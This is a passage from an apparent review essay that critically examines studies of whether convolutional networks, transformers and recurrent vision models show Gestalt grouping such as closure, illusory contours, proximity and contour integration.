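Part of the reversal may come from how $C$ is calculated. Some networks give all simple line drawings nearly the same direction in activation space. If the two similarities in a triple were 0.99 and 0.98, $C$ would be only 0.01. For vectors of length 1, however, those similarities correspond to Euclidean distances of 0.14 and 0.20, so the disordered corners would be about 40 per cent further from the triangle than the aligned ones. A measure based on relative distance would easily detect this difference. If ResNet-50 and MobileNet are such networks, their $C$ near 0 is weak evidence either way. Plotting the two similarities separately would show whether they are.

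The experiments also measure different things. None of the images in the configural test contains a complete square. A network passes if the aligned pieces differ more from the misaligned ones than the original pairs differed from each other, which it could do by responding to alignment without relating the pieces to a whole shape. Kim and colleagues' measure, however, requires some resemblance to a complete triangle at a different orientation. ResNet-50 could therefore register alignment without representing aligned corners as a rotated triangle.

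Zhang and colleagues single out VGG16 and DenseNet-121 as the two networks that show closure consistently, which is true if one counts every reliable effect, however small. But DenseNet-121 showed almost no effect on the triangles, and VGG16's effect reached only 0.03 on the Kanizsa squares. The configural effects appeared only when most of each side was visible, typically 60 per cent or more. With shorter lines, nearly all the networks had negative values, meaning that the extra pieces made the images harder to tell apart.

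Zhang and colleagues found that networks with a higher Brain-Score for the primary visual cortex were more likely to show the configural effect. Brain-Score is a benchmark that compares network activations with brain recordings. For the Kanizsa squares, the five networks with the highest scores were the five that showed the effect. However, DenseNet, which showed it, scored 0.497, while Inception, which did not, scored 0.496. With so narrow a margin and only nine networks, the relation needs to be replicated on a larger set before anyone builds on it.

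### Why fragments and Kanizsa figures give different answers

Zhang and colleagues found that Kanizsa triangles produced almost no increase on the similarity measure in any network. The largest increase was about 0.001 per pixel, in EfficientNet, compared with more than 0.003 for line fragments in the same network. On the configural measure, eight networks succeeded with line fragments and five with Kanizsa squares.

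Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be better at amodal than at modal completion. A Kanizsa triangle involves both, since observers see a white triangle in front (modal) and three whole discs continuing behind it (amodal). Baker and colleagues had already considered that a network might do one without the other. They argue that the same mechanism produces both in people, so such a network would still differ from human vision. Psychologists disagree about whether the mechanism is the same, as Kim and colleagues note, and results from networks can't resolve the question.

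A simpler explanation is that the discs dominate the comparison. Line fragments consist of lines, as the complete triangle does, while a Kanizsa figure consists mostly of large black shapes that the triangle doesn't contain. Suppose we add a fourth unit to the invented three-unit layer, and it responds only to discs. The complete triangle becomes (0, 3, 4, 0), and the two Kanizsa figures become (0, 4, 3, 12) and (3, 0, 4, 12). The similarities to the triangle fall to 24/65 and 16/65, or 0.37 and 0.25, so $C$ drops from 0.32 to 0.12 even though the response to the triangle hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that a classifier has to use everything in the image, so the discs act as noise. They also warn that they could not entirely eliminate pixel overlap with figures this large.

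The configural test avoids much of this problem because every composite image contains four discs. ResNet-50, DenseNet and MobileNet showed the effect in this test, which supports the idea that the discs had obscured something. But the discs cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect in these three networks was still smaller with discs than with fragments. In Inception, EfficientNet and ShuffleNet, it was present for fragments and negative for discs.

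The discs also have real cut edges that lie on the sides of the illusory triangle and meet at its corners, so a network can detect these edges locally. The network would have to add only the part of each side that crosses blank paper, and neither measure isolates that part.

### Recognising shapes with pieces missing

In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks through Gestalt Theory*, Amanatiadis, Kaburlasos and Kosmatopoulos (2018) trained AlexNet to name complete handwritten digits, then tested whether it could still name them with gaps. Recognition held up until about 30 per cent of the digit was hidden and then fell suddenly, and they reported that the network has closure up to that limit. But 70 per cent of a digit is often enough to identify it, and they did not test the same visible parts in a disordered arrangement for comparison. The experiment measures tolerance of missing information,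 which a network could have without closure.

Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, using nine networks and a stricter criterion. They trained a new final layer for each network on 320 images of complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides, leaving the other layers unchanged, and then tested the networks on polygons with the middle of every side removed. VGG16 and SqueezeNet classified about 90 per cent of the complete polygons correctly, while EfficientNet and MobileNet classified only 40 to 50 per cent correctly. Accuracy fell sharply for every network as soon as 10 per cent of each side was missing, but it stayed well above the chance level of 10 per cent until 20 to 30 per cent of each side was missing. The researchers expected a network with closure to keep a stable accuracy,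 so they concluded that none of the nine had it.

Their criterion seems too severe. The final layer had been trained on the same complete polygons used in the test, so the drop between no gap and a small gap combines the effect of the missing contour with the effect of moving from familiar images to new ones. Testing complete polygons in positions or sizes the layer had not seen would separate the two effects. The task also has little to do with closure when the polygons have many sides. People see an 11-sided polygon with small gaps as a closed shape but may be unable to tell at a glance whether it has 11 sides or 12.

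So the polygon result doesn't contradict the positive values of $C$ in VGG16 and SqueezeNet. A corner fragment can be nearer to a triangle, on average, than disordered corners are and still fall on the wrong side of a final layer's boundary between triangles and squares. The result does show that the representations are not similar enough for a simple readout trained on whole shapes to work on broken ones, whereas people can recognize broken shapes without any practice.

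### Networks with feedback

All the networks discussed so far pass information in one direction, from the image to the output. Baker and colleagues suggested that feedback connections from later layers might help a network fill in the gap, although they believed that people do this without feedback. Pang and colleagues cite recordings suggesting that illusory contours do depend on feedback, from the second visual area of the cortex to the first.

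They tested the idea with predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the visual system tries to predict the activity of the level below and uses the errors to correct itself. Their network had three layers and updated each one over ten time steps. In simplified form, the rule for layer $n$ is

$$e_n(t+1) = \beta F_n + \lambda B_n + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t) - \alpha \nabla \epsilon_{n-1}(t).$$

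Here $e_n$ is the layer's activity, $F_n$ is the input from the layer below, and $B_n$ is the prediction from the layer above. The last term adjusts the layer's activity to reduce the error $\epsilon_{n-1}$ in its prediction of the layer below. With their usual settings of $\beta$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = $\alpha$ = 0.1, a layer keeps 70 per cent of its previous activity at each step, and the other terms determine the rest. The top layer gets no prediction because there is no layer above it.

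Pang and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct small natural photographs, without labels, and then to distinguish real squares from sets of four notched discs in random orientations, which suggest no shape. They then tested it on discs turned to form a Kanizsa square. Given only those two categories, the network with feedback classified this unfamiliar figure as a square more often than comparable networks without feedback did. Its reconstructions also changed in brightness where the illusory contour should be. Removing either the training on photographs or the feedback that corrects errors eliminated most or all of the illusion, and adding the same feedback to the deeper VGG network produced the illusion there.

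This is better evidence of filling in than a similarity score, because the reconstruction shows where in the picture the network's activity has changed. If the network were only recognising correctly oriented corners, we would not expect the blank region between them to change. But Pang and colleagues chose the values of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ because they were sufficient to produce the illusion, so the experiment shows that this kind of feedback can create an illusory contour, but not that networks with feedback generally will.

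Lotter and colleagues (2020) had earlier examined PredNet, a predictive coding network that learns from video. According to Pang and colleagues, units in PredNet responded to illusory contours with a time course comparable to that of neurons in monkey visual cortex. Lotter and colleagues looked only at these responses, without collecting a decision from the network or reconstructing an image. The units may therefore have been reacting to the inward-facing corners. Pang and colleagues raise the same doubt about Kim's triangles.

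Feedback may not be necessary for a network to represent illusory contours. In a conference abstract, *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks Trained with Object Recognition*, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) searched for an input image that would produce the same activations in ordinary classification networks as an illusory figure does, while constraining the pixels where the inducing shapes stood. When they used activations from the early layers of several convolutional networks, the illusory shape was visible in the recovered image. It was not visible when they used untrained networks or control figures.

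The method addresses Kim and colleagues' criticism of Baker because it starts from the internal representation and works back to a picture. It also finds the effect in early layers, where Kim and colleagues found closure to be weak or absent. The abstract omits details needed to judge how much this proves. The original figure, with its gaps empty, would match its own activations perfectly, so something must have led the search to a different image, presumably the constraint on the inducing shapes. The negative results for untrained networks and control figures make it unlikely that the search draws shapes regardless of the network or figure, but the evidence would be stronger if it included a measure of how strong the recovered contours are compared with those people see.

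### Abutting gratings

The abutting-grating illusion has nothing like the cut disc edges that complicate every Kanizsa experiment. It consists of thin parallel lines, with the lines inside some region shifted so that they fall between the lines outside it. People see a sharp boundary where the two sets of line ends meet. *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022) explains that colour and brightness don't differ across this boundary, and that a standard edge-detection program doesn't find it.

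*A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that tested nine networks for closure) describes a test that Fan and colleagues built on this illusion. They redrew handwritten digits as abutting gratings, so a network that has learned ordinary digits can take the test without further training. They tested 109 models, including convolutional networks and transformers, and the vast majority performed close to random guessing.

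The new network from Zhang and colleagues has four stages modelled on areas of the visual cortex, with feedback between neighbouring stages and an additional task of detecting edges. It identified more than 98 per cent of the digits correctly when the lines were 6 pixels apart. In an ablation study, they assembled the network one component at a time and found that feedback helped but was not the main source of the improvement. Averaged over all six line spacings and four line directions, adding feedback raised accuracy from 21 to 27 per cent. Replacing the first layer with a block that views the image at several scales then raised it to 54 per cent, and the remaining components raised it to 73 per cent.

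The finished network's accuracy varied oddly with spacing. It was between 77 and 99 per cent at 6, 10 and 14 pixels, but between 28 and 58 per cent at 8 and 12. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a perceptual bias within the network and note that human performance also varies with spacing, though human vision would be unlikely to alternate between high and low accuracy as spacing increases.

One possible cause is the way the network samples the image. The usual construction shifts the lines by half their spacing, which is an odd number of pixels for spacings of 6, 10 and 14, and an even number for 4, 8 and 12. The multi-scale block moves across the image in steps of two pixels, and some of its filters also skip pixels. A filter that reads only every second row would pick up lines on even rows and miss lines on odd ones. After an odd shift, it could respond to the lines outside the digit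 but not to those inside it, which would turn the illusory boundary into a real difference in brightness. As this explanation predicts, adding the block produced the largest gains at spacings of 6, 10 and 14. One test would be to keep the lines 8 pixels apart and shift them by 3 pixels instead of 4. People would see almost the same figure, so a large jump in the network's accuracy would mean it was detecting the sampling pattern and not the contour.

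## Proximity, orientation and alignment in simple patterns

Kanizsa figures and gratings have so many parts that it is hard to tell which of them a network responds to. Patterns of two or three dots are easier to analyse. A single dot has only a position, but a pair also has a distance and an angle, and a researcher can change either without changing the other.

### How added context helps people

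In 1977 the psychologist James Pomerantz, with Sager and Stoever, devised a way to measure what such relations contribute to perception. The method uses two images that differ slightly, such as a diagonal line leaning right and one leaning left. Participants see one image in three quadrants of a screen and the other in the fourth, and have to find the odd quadrant as fast as possible. The researchers then add the same context, such as an L-shaped corner, to all four quadrants and time the search again.

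The context is the same in every quadrant, so it carries no information about which one is odd. Wagemans and colleagues, in the second part of their review, explain that adding such context normally slows people down, because it makes the images more alike and gives people more to process. If C is the context, finding a lone BC among ACs takes longer than finding a lone B among As. Adding corners to diagonals speeds up the search instead, because the corner forms a triangle with one diagonal and an arrow with the other. Stupina (2010), in the thesis *Perceptual Organization in Vision*, reports search times of 1,884 milliseconds for the diagonals alone and 749 milliseconds with the corners. Shifting the parts slightly removes this advantage.

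Pomerantz called the gain a configural superiority effect, and its opposite a configural inferiority effect. He explained the gain by proposing that the combination has emergent features, which people detect faster than the difference in slope that produced them. A triangle is closed and has no free line ends, whereas an arrow is open, has three free line ends, and has a different kind of junction. Stupina concludes that arrows and triangles differ in too many ways to show which feature causes the gain.

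Pomerantz and Portillo (2011), in *Grouping and emergent features in vision*, therefore started again with dots. Adding a second dot creates a distance (proximity) and an angle (orientation). A third dot can create symmetry or linearity (all three dots on a straight line), and a fourth can create surroundedness (one dot inside the triangle formed by the others). All these features can be compared by how much time people save relative to single dots. Biscione and Bowers, who took their human data from this study, report savings of 0.38 seconds for proximity, 0.36 for linearity and 0.22 for orientation.

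Biscione and Bowers later claim that some networks reproduce this order, so its reliability matters. They also express the savings as speed-ups of 11, 29 and 26 per cent, which would make proximity the weakest feature instead of the strongest. Together, the two sets of figures imply that people needed about 3.5 seconds for single dots in the proximity test, 1.2 in the linearity test and 0.85 in the orientation test. Either the single-dot displays differed greatly in difficulty or some of the numbers are wrong.

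A later experiment casts more doubt on the order. Costa, Orsten-Hooge and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Signatures of the Configural Superiority Effect and Fundamental Emergent Features*, repeated the dot task with sixteen people, showing each display for 200 milliseconds. Proximity, orientation, linearity and surroundedness all made people faster and more accurate than with single dots, but no feature differed reliably from any other. Sixteen people are probably too few to detect a 0.02-second difference between proximity and linearity. Still, the well-supported finding in people is that each feature helps, so a network that ranks the features differently has not necessarily failed to match people.

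Do people really use the relation between the dots, or only the positions? Hawkins, Houpt and colleagues (2015), in *Can two dots form a Gestalt?*, tested this by asking people to detect a change in a pair of dots. When both dots move, a person who tracks the two positions separately has two chances to notice, and so would respond faster than when only one dot moves. To allow for this, they calculated a capacity coefficient,

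$$C(t) = \frac{H_{LR}(t)}{H_L(t) + H_R(t)},$$

where $H(t)$ is minus the logarithm of the proportion of trials still unanswered at time $t$, and the subscripts show whether the left dot, the right dot or both had moved. Suppose that half the trials are still unanswered after 400 milliseconds when one dot moves. Two independent detectors would leave a quarter unanswered when both move, which gives a coefficient of exactly 1.

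Hawkins and colleagues compared trials in which moving the dots changed their arrangement with trials in which the dots moved just as far but kept the same distance and angle between them. The results favoured the view that people respond to the arrangement itself.

### Sixteen networks and the dot patterns

Networks of the usual kind have no reaction times, so Biscione and Bowers used the distance between activation vectors as a measure of how easily a network could tell two images apart. Let $D_{\text{base}}$ be the Euclidean distance at some layer between the two original images, and $D_{\text{comp}}$ the distance after the researchers have added the same context to both. The configural effect is

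$$\frac{D_{\text{comp}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{comp}} + D_{\text{base}}}.$$

The effect is 1/5 if the context increases the distance from 2 to 3, and 1/3 if it doubles the distance.

They tested sixteen networks:

- Eight were convolutional classifiers. Five were standard designs (AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 and Inception V3) and three took their design partly from the primate visual system (CORnet-S, VOneCORnet-S and VOneResNet50).
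- Four were vision transformers trained to classify.
- Four learned without labels: two DINO transformers, the convolutional network SimCLR, and PredNet, which learned to predict the next frame of video from a car-mounted camera.

For each of the three features, the researchers generated 500 sets of dot images and showed every image to the network separately. In each set, the base images had one dot each, in different places, and the composite images added one or two dots in the same places to every base image.

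At the output layer, the convolutional classifiers' results were closest to people's. According to Biscione and Bowers, all eight had positive effects for proximity and linearity, and four also had a positive effect for orientation. The effect was largest for proximity and smallest for orientation. However, their discussion section says that VGG19 generally failed to show superiority in this experiment, so "all eight" is probably too high. The transformer classifiers always had a positive effect for proximity on the noisy background used for the main results, but their effects for the other two features were inconsistent. On plain backgrounds, even proximity sometimes had a negative effect. PredNet and the DINO models had negative effects throughout.

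This comparison does not isolate the effect of labels, because three of the four networks trained without them also differ from the convolutional classifiers in other ways. The DINO models are transformers, and PredNet is a recurrent network trained on video. Only SimCLR combines an ordinary convolutional design with training on unlabelled photographs, and it had positive effects for proximity and linearity. The last layers also have different functions, since a classifier outputs a list of category scores while PredNet outputs a predicted picture.

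### What the choice of metric changes

Longer activation vectors alone can produce a configural effect when it is measured with Euclidean distance. Suppose a layer has two units, and their activations are (3, 4) for one base image and (4, 3) for the other. The distance between these vectors is 1.41. If the context doubles every activation, the vectors become (6, 8) and (8, 6), the distance doubles to 2.83, and the configural effect is 0.33. The cosine similarity stays at 0.96. Biscione and Bowers also calculated a cosine version of the effect, the similarity of the base pair minus the similarity of the composite pair, which would be 0 in this example.

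This is a concern for the dot experiment because a network may well respond more strongly to two dots than to one. A positive Euclidean effect could then reflect only the added dot. Even if later layers can use vector length, a general increase in activation is not evidence that the network represents a relation between the dots.

Under cosine similarity, orientation had a negative effect in every network except SimCLR, and many networks lost the effect of linearity. Proximity had a positive effect in every network, including PredNet and the DINO models, where its effect was negative under Euclidean distance. The failure of the self-supervised models on proximity therefore depends on the metric, as does the success of the classifiers on orientation.

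The two measures err in opposite directions. Euclidean distance can rise just because activations grow. Cosine similarity tends to rise when two images gain the same content, as it does with shared pixels, and this pushes the effect below 0. An effect that is positive by both measures is therefore fairly convincing. Only proximity meets this standard in most of the convolutional classifiers, and orientation meets it in none of them.

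The order of the features was the same under Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The second measure is a useful check because the linearity images contain three dots and the orientation images only two. The extra dot might have produced linearity's larger Euclidean effect by raising the activations, but because the images share that dot, it should have reduced linearity's effect under cosine similarity. However, the human order is itself in doubt, so agreement with it means less than it seems.

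### Line figures

The second experiment used seventeen sets of images from the 1977 study, including figures built from line segments. The researchers tested each set as drawn, then 500 times with random shifts, rotations and changes of size, applying the same change to all the images in a set. They concentrated on the five sets that had helped people most, with speed-ups of 40 to 180 per cent, and the five that had hindered them most.

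Three of the helpful sets had positive effects at the output layer of every network trained to classify, including transformers. Of those networks, only Inception, CORnet-S and VOneCORnet-S had positive effects for the other two sets. In almost every network, the set that helped people most had a smaller effect than the set that helped them second most. Almost every network also had a positive effect for at least one of the five sets that hinder people, which is harder to reconcile with human-like grouping than a few missing effects would be.

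The redrawn figures make it unlikely that familiarity with triangles explains the networks' successes, so Biscione and Bowers suggest that the networks respond to closedness. But closed and open figures also differ in other ways, such as the number of free line ends, and the redrawn figures do not control for these differences.

Across all seventeen sets, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a network's effects and people's was positive for every network except PredNet and one DINO model, but it was never significant at the 1 per cent level. With only seventeen sets, tau would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant, which means that the network's effects and people's would have to put 73 per cent of all pairs of sets in the same order. A moderate relation may therefore exist, and Biscione and Bowers describe the agreement as moderate in an appendix. The fourteen positive correlations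 out of sixteen are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the networks were tested on the same seventeen sets and a few easy sets could have raised every correlation.

SimCLR was the most human-like of the self-supervised models, yet it had the lowest overall Brain-Score in Biscione and Bowers's table, 0.160 against 0.432 for ResNet-152. This also appears to conflict with the relation that Zhang and colleagues reported between closure and similarity to the brain, but it does not refute that relation, which concerned only the score for the primary visual cortex.

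### Where in a network grouping appears

The effect of the added dots was close to zero in the early layers and reversed in the middle ones. The line figures gave much the same pattern. Psychologists generally assume that grouping comes before recognition and helps make it possible, so Biscione and Bowers conclude that networks process images differently from people. They point to recordings that place configural superiority in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to shape and precedes the areas that identify objects. Researchers often compare a network's output layer with those later areas.

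The absence of an effect in the early layers of a convolutional network tells us very little, since the measure more or less guarantees it. A unit there covers only a small part of the image. When the context dot lies far from the other dots, the units around it respond identically to both composite images, and their activations cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. On a plain background $D_{\text{comp}}$ then equals $D_{\text{base}}$, and the effect is exactly 0. (This argument doesn't cover transformers, where distant patches can interact from the first layer.)

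The negative effects in middle layers are more informative, but they don't show that grouping is absent there. Many convolutional networks pass on only the largest response in each neighbourhood. Such a unit responds differently to images with and without a dot in its neighbourhood, but the difference disappears if the context puts a dot there in both images. Suppose that 100 units each differ by 1 between the base images, so the distance is 10. The context removes the difference in 50 of them, while 20 other units, which respond to the spacing of the dots, now differ by 1. The distance falls to $\sqrt{70}$, or about 8.4, and the configural effect is −0.09, even though 20 units in the layer respond to proximity.

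The last layer of a classifier only takes weighted sums of the activations it receives, which can magnify an existing interaction between two dots but can't create one. This also suggests that something before the output layer responds to the dots jointly. Tolerance of position may explain why the effect becomes visible so late. A classifier has to name an object wherever it appears, so its output should change little when a single dot moves. This makes $D_{\text{base}}$ small, so a change in the pattern stands out more easily. The design of Hawkins and colleagues would suit a test of this in which two dots move by equal amounts, once with and once without a change in their arrangement, and the resulting distances are compared at every layer.

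Some evidence from the brain fits this sequence. Costa and colleagues describe an imaging study by Kubilius and others in which activity in the primary visual cortex distinguished single lines better than arrows and triangles, while the lateral occipital complex showed the reverse. Human vision, too, seems to distinguish the parts better at first and the wholes better later. A patient with damage to the lateral occipital complex told the parts apart better than the wholes. But another imaging study, by Fox and others, found a more gradual change that was already detectable in the primary visual cortex, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against assuming that emergent features belong to late areas. Costa and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found the clearest differences between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, which is early but leaves time for signals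 to pass back and forth between areas.

The remaining argument is that the advantage for the whole appears before object identification in people, but only at the output in most of the networks. This may be a real difference, but the argument assumes that the lateral occipital complex does not correspond to the very end of a network, and nobody has established which layer it corresponds to.

Kim and colleagues' finding of closure in the middle layers of Inception also needs an explanation, particularly because Inception was one of the sixteen networks in which Biscione and Bowers found negative effects in those layers. The stimuli differ, since corner fragments have lines that point at one another and dots do not. But the simplicity of dots cannot be the whole reason, because Biscione and Bowers' line figures gave negative effects in the middle layers too. The metric cannot be the whole reason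 either, because Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, and Biscione and Bowers still found mostly negative effects in these layers when they used it.

Biscione and Bowers suggest that the type of layer matters. AlexNet showed positive effects in its inner fully connected layers in both experiments, and VGG19 did for three of the line figures. The transformers are evidence against this suggestion, because they did not show grouping consistently even though all the layers measured in them were fully connected. Inception is also evidence against it, because Kim and colleagues found closure in its convolutional layers. A fully connected layer may make a configural effect easier to detect, perhaps by combining information from all positions, but it isn't necessary for closure.

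The results seem most likely to differ because the studies used different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared aligned corners with disordered corners, so both images contained the same amount of drawing and any general negative effect of clutter cancelled out. Biscione and Bowers compared images with context to images without it, so grouping had to outweigh the effect of clutter to produce a positive value. Both results can therefore be true of the same layer. Costa and colleagues used control displays that would help to test this explanation, with the same lines and corners placed so that they do not create the strong emergent features. If the middle layers of Inception separated arrows from triangles better than they separated the two versions of this control, they would show grouping even though both configural effects were negative.

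### Models trained on abstract patterns

The configural effect describes how a network distinguishes whole images. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of one image that people group together have similar embeddings. They used DINO's method to train small vision transformers, two on photographs and five on procedural images, which are abstract colours and textures generated by simple programs. Because procedural images contain no objects, the models trained on them offer a way to find out which regularities in the training images matter.

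For each test image, the researchers reduced the patch embeddings to their principal components, the few directions along which the embeddings vary most. They compared these with a drawing of how people would divide the image, and calculated $R^2$, the share of the total variance that this division explains. Suppose one group has two patches with values of 1 and 3 on one component, and the other has two with values of 5 and 7. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 4 add up to 20. Replacing each value with its group mean, 2 or 6, reduces this sum to 16, so $R^2$ is 16/20, or 80 per cent.

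In the table, "Kanizsa" refers to illusory figures, "connection" to elements joined by a line or contact, and "enclosure" to elements inside a boundary as opposed to identical ones outside it. Shaders are short graphics programs. "Mixup" blends several images, and "KML" uses the colour regions of one image as a stencil to combine two others. The StyleGAN images come from an untrained image generator. All scores are percentages.

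| Training images | Proximity | Similarity | Continuity | Closure | Kanizsa | Enclosure | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 24.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 53.1 | 21.7 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Places photographs | 47.1 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 25.6 | 11.7 |
| Shaders KML Mixup | 65.1 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 36.1 | 10.4 | 31.9 | 45.1 |
| Shaders KML | 52.0 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 34.5 | 14.6 | 64.8 | 52.7 |
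| Shaders Mixup | 30.2 | 4.3 | 31.1 | 22.8 | 15.4 | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| Shaders | 12.1 | 50.9 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 8.7 |
| StyleGAN | 7.9 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 21.7 | 20.4 |
| None (random weights) | 4.3 | 21.9 | 13.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| None (raw pixel colours) | 28.9 | 73.4 | 28.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 13.4 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that, except for closure, none of the models has Gestalt perception. Closure does stand out, with every trained model scoring at least 22.8 while the untrained model and the raw pixels score about 1. But several other high scores don't fit the conclusion. The best result for proximity is 65.1, well above both baselines, and the best for enclosure is 64.8. By the same measure, the ImageNet model scores 63.7 against human-labelled outlines in ordinary photographs from the COCO collection. It would be odd to accept 63.7 as good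 segmentation and treat 65.1 for proximity as no grouping at all.

Other high scores are weaker evidence of grouping than they appear. The StyleGAN model scores 64.8 on similarity, but raw colours score 73.4, so the model has lost some of the grouping information in the pixels. The ImageNet model has lost nearly all of it, and its proximity score of 24.4 is also below that of the raw pixels. Even a proximity score above the baselines may not reflect proximity as people experience it, because neighbouring patches could have similar embeddings for reasons unrelated to grouping.

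The two DINO models in Biscione and Bowers' experiment had negative Euclidean effects for proximity, while some of the models trained here by the same method score well on proximity. These results are compatible because a model can give nearby dots similar embeddings even if its overall representation changes little when the distance between the dots changes.

For the procedural models, using stencils instead of plain shader images raises the score for connection from 8.7 to 52.7, for enclosure from 26.0 to 64.8 and for proximity from 12.1 to 52.0. The stencils add regions with distinct boundaries, and a model that learns to match different crops of such an image might come to represent each region as a unit. If so, some grouping could come from bounded regions in the training images, without any knowledge of objects. However, the scores for closure hardly change, and those for continuity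 and similarity fall. The table also has only one model for each kind of training image. Training several copies from different random starting weights would test whether these differences are stable.

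## Good continuation and the joining of fragments into contours

To study contours longer than a row of three dots, psychologists hide them in clutter. The display that Field, Hayes and Hess introduced in 1993 is filled with Gabor patches, which are small blurred discs of parallel stripes. Most have random orientations, but a few lie along an invisible path and are aligned with it, and people see these as a line winding through the rest. Researchers call the display a "snake in the grass". The patches are evenly spread, so proximity does not reveal the path, and an observer has to relate the orientation of each patch to those of its neighbours.

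People detect a path best when it is straight. Their accuracy falls as the turn between neighbouring patches increases, though it stays above chance even for sharp bends. The path is harder to find when the patches lie across it, like the rungs of a ladder, and people do little better than guess when the patches are all slanted relative to it (reviewed in Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic, 2025, *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*).

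### The association field

A single long, thin filter could detect a straight row of patches but not a strongly curved one. Hess, May and Dumoulin (2013) compare people's performance on curved paths with that of such a filter, and propose that the visual system instead links many small detectors through an association field, a region around each element in which other elements can support it. A neighbour supports the element if it is close enough, looks similar and lies on a smooth curve with it.

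Suppose every patch starts with a response of 1, and at each step its response becomes 1 plus 0.2 times the sum of the responses of the neighbours aligned with it. These numbers are invented to show how a path could come to stand out. A patch in the grass has no aligned neighbours and stays at 1. After one step, a patch inside the path has risen to 1.4 and a patch at either end to 1.2. After two steps, the patches deep inside the path are at 1.56, those next to the ends at 1.52 and the end patches at 1.28. The end of the path has now affected the patch beside the end patch, and its effect reaches one patch further along the path with each step.

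The primary visual cortex has long horizontal connections between cells that could carry this support, and many researchers regard them as the basis of the association field. Reuther and colleagues tested this account by asking twelve observers to look for paths at three distances from the centre of gaze, varying the spacing of the patches and the turns between them. At 7 degrees from the centre, observers needed a contrast of only about 17 or 18 per cent, almost regardless of spacing. At 10.5 and 15.75 degrees, the contrast they needed rose steeply with spacing, and many could not do the task with the widest gaps. The association field therefore fits central vision better than peripheral vision. Even in central vision it needs some revision, because early models predicted that support would weaken as the distance between patches grew.

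### Pathfinder and the case for recurrence

In a recurrent process, a layer's output feeds back into the same layer, so elements can support each other over several steps. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, asked whether an artificial network needs such a process. In their Pathfinder task, a network sees two dashed curves among shorter distractors and has to report whether two small circles lie on the same curve. The curves had 6, 9 or 14 dashes, with a million images for each length.

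Their own network had a single recurrent layer, the hGRU. At each step, every position inhibits and then excites the positions around it through a learned 15 by 15 kernel. With eight steps, the network was nearly perfect at every length. It needed at least four steps for curves of 6 dashes, six steps for 9 dashes and eight for 14, as one would expect if information spreads along the curve. People also show a trade-off between speed and accuracy as the two ends of a curve get further apart.

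Small feedforward networks with one layer could handle only the shortest curves, and among those with five layers, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving the task for the longest curves. But ResNet-152, a very deep classifier, solved the task at every length, as did FCN and U-Net, which were designed to label each pixel. SegNet, a similar design, also reached high accuracy. These networks had between 200 and nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the hGRU. The Pathfinder results therefore showed that recurrence allows a network to trace contours with far fewer parameters, but not that contour tracing requires recurrence.

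A larger receptive field may explain part of the saving, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Five layers of 15 by 15 filters give a receptive field 71 pixels across, unless the network shrinks the grid between layers, and the images were 150 pixels wide. The hGRU applies its kernel twice per step, so after eight steps its receptive field can cover the whole image. But Linsley and colleagues also gave some feedforward networks an operation that lets distant positions interact directly, and it made no visible difference.

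The study's best evidence for the association field is that the hGRU's kernel, after training, excited positions in line with an edge and inhibited those at right angles to it, although nobody had programmed this pattern. The pattern was more regular when the network learned to find contours in photographs, which fits the idea that good continuation reflects the structure of natural scenes.

There is also a general reason to doubt that recurrence is strictly necessary for a task of fixed size. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates the standard equivalence between a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps and a deeper feedforward network whose layers share their weights. Eight steps of the hGRU could be rewritten as such a feedforward network. The open questions are whether ordinary training finds a feedforward solution, how many parameters and examples it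 needs, and whether the solution still works on paths longer than those in training.

### A feedforward network that finds contours

In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) trained a linear probe on each layer of AlexNet to distinguish images that contained a contour from images that did not. Each image had 256 Gabor patches in a slightly irregular grid. In half the images, 12 of the patches formed a path. Each of these images was matched with one that had the same patches in the same places, but with those 12 rotated at random. Chance accuracy was therefore 50 per cent.

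With random weights, no layer of AlexNet exceeded 60 per cent. After training on ImageNet, the best layer reached 68 per cent. Doshi and colleagues then fine-tuned the network by training all of its weights further on about 5,000 of the contour images, and the best layer reached 94.3 per cent on new images. Learning to name objects had therefore given the network a modest sensitivity to contours, but most of its final ability came from training on the contour task.

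Doshi and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to uncover hidden capacities. This is true of the architecture, which can evidently support contour detection, but the pretrained representation may not have contained the contour information. Training AlexNet from random weights on the same fine-tuning images would show how much pretraining on photographs contributed.

The fine-tuned network seems to use good continuation. Doshi and colleagues moved the patches of the path sideways by up to 8 pixels. This kept the patches close together and preserved their orientations, but misaligned them. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift increased and was near chance at 8 pixels, half the visible width of a patch. A network that relied on clusters of similar orientations would have lost less accuracy.

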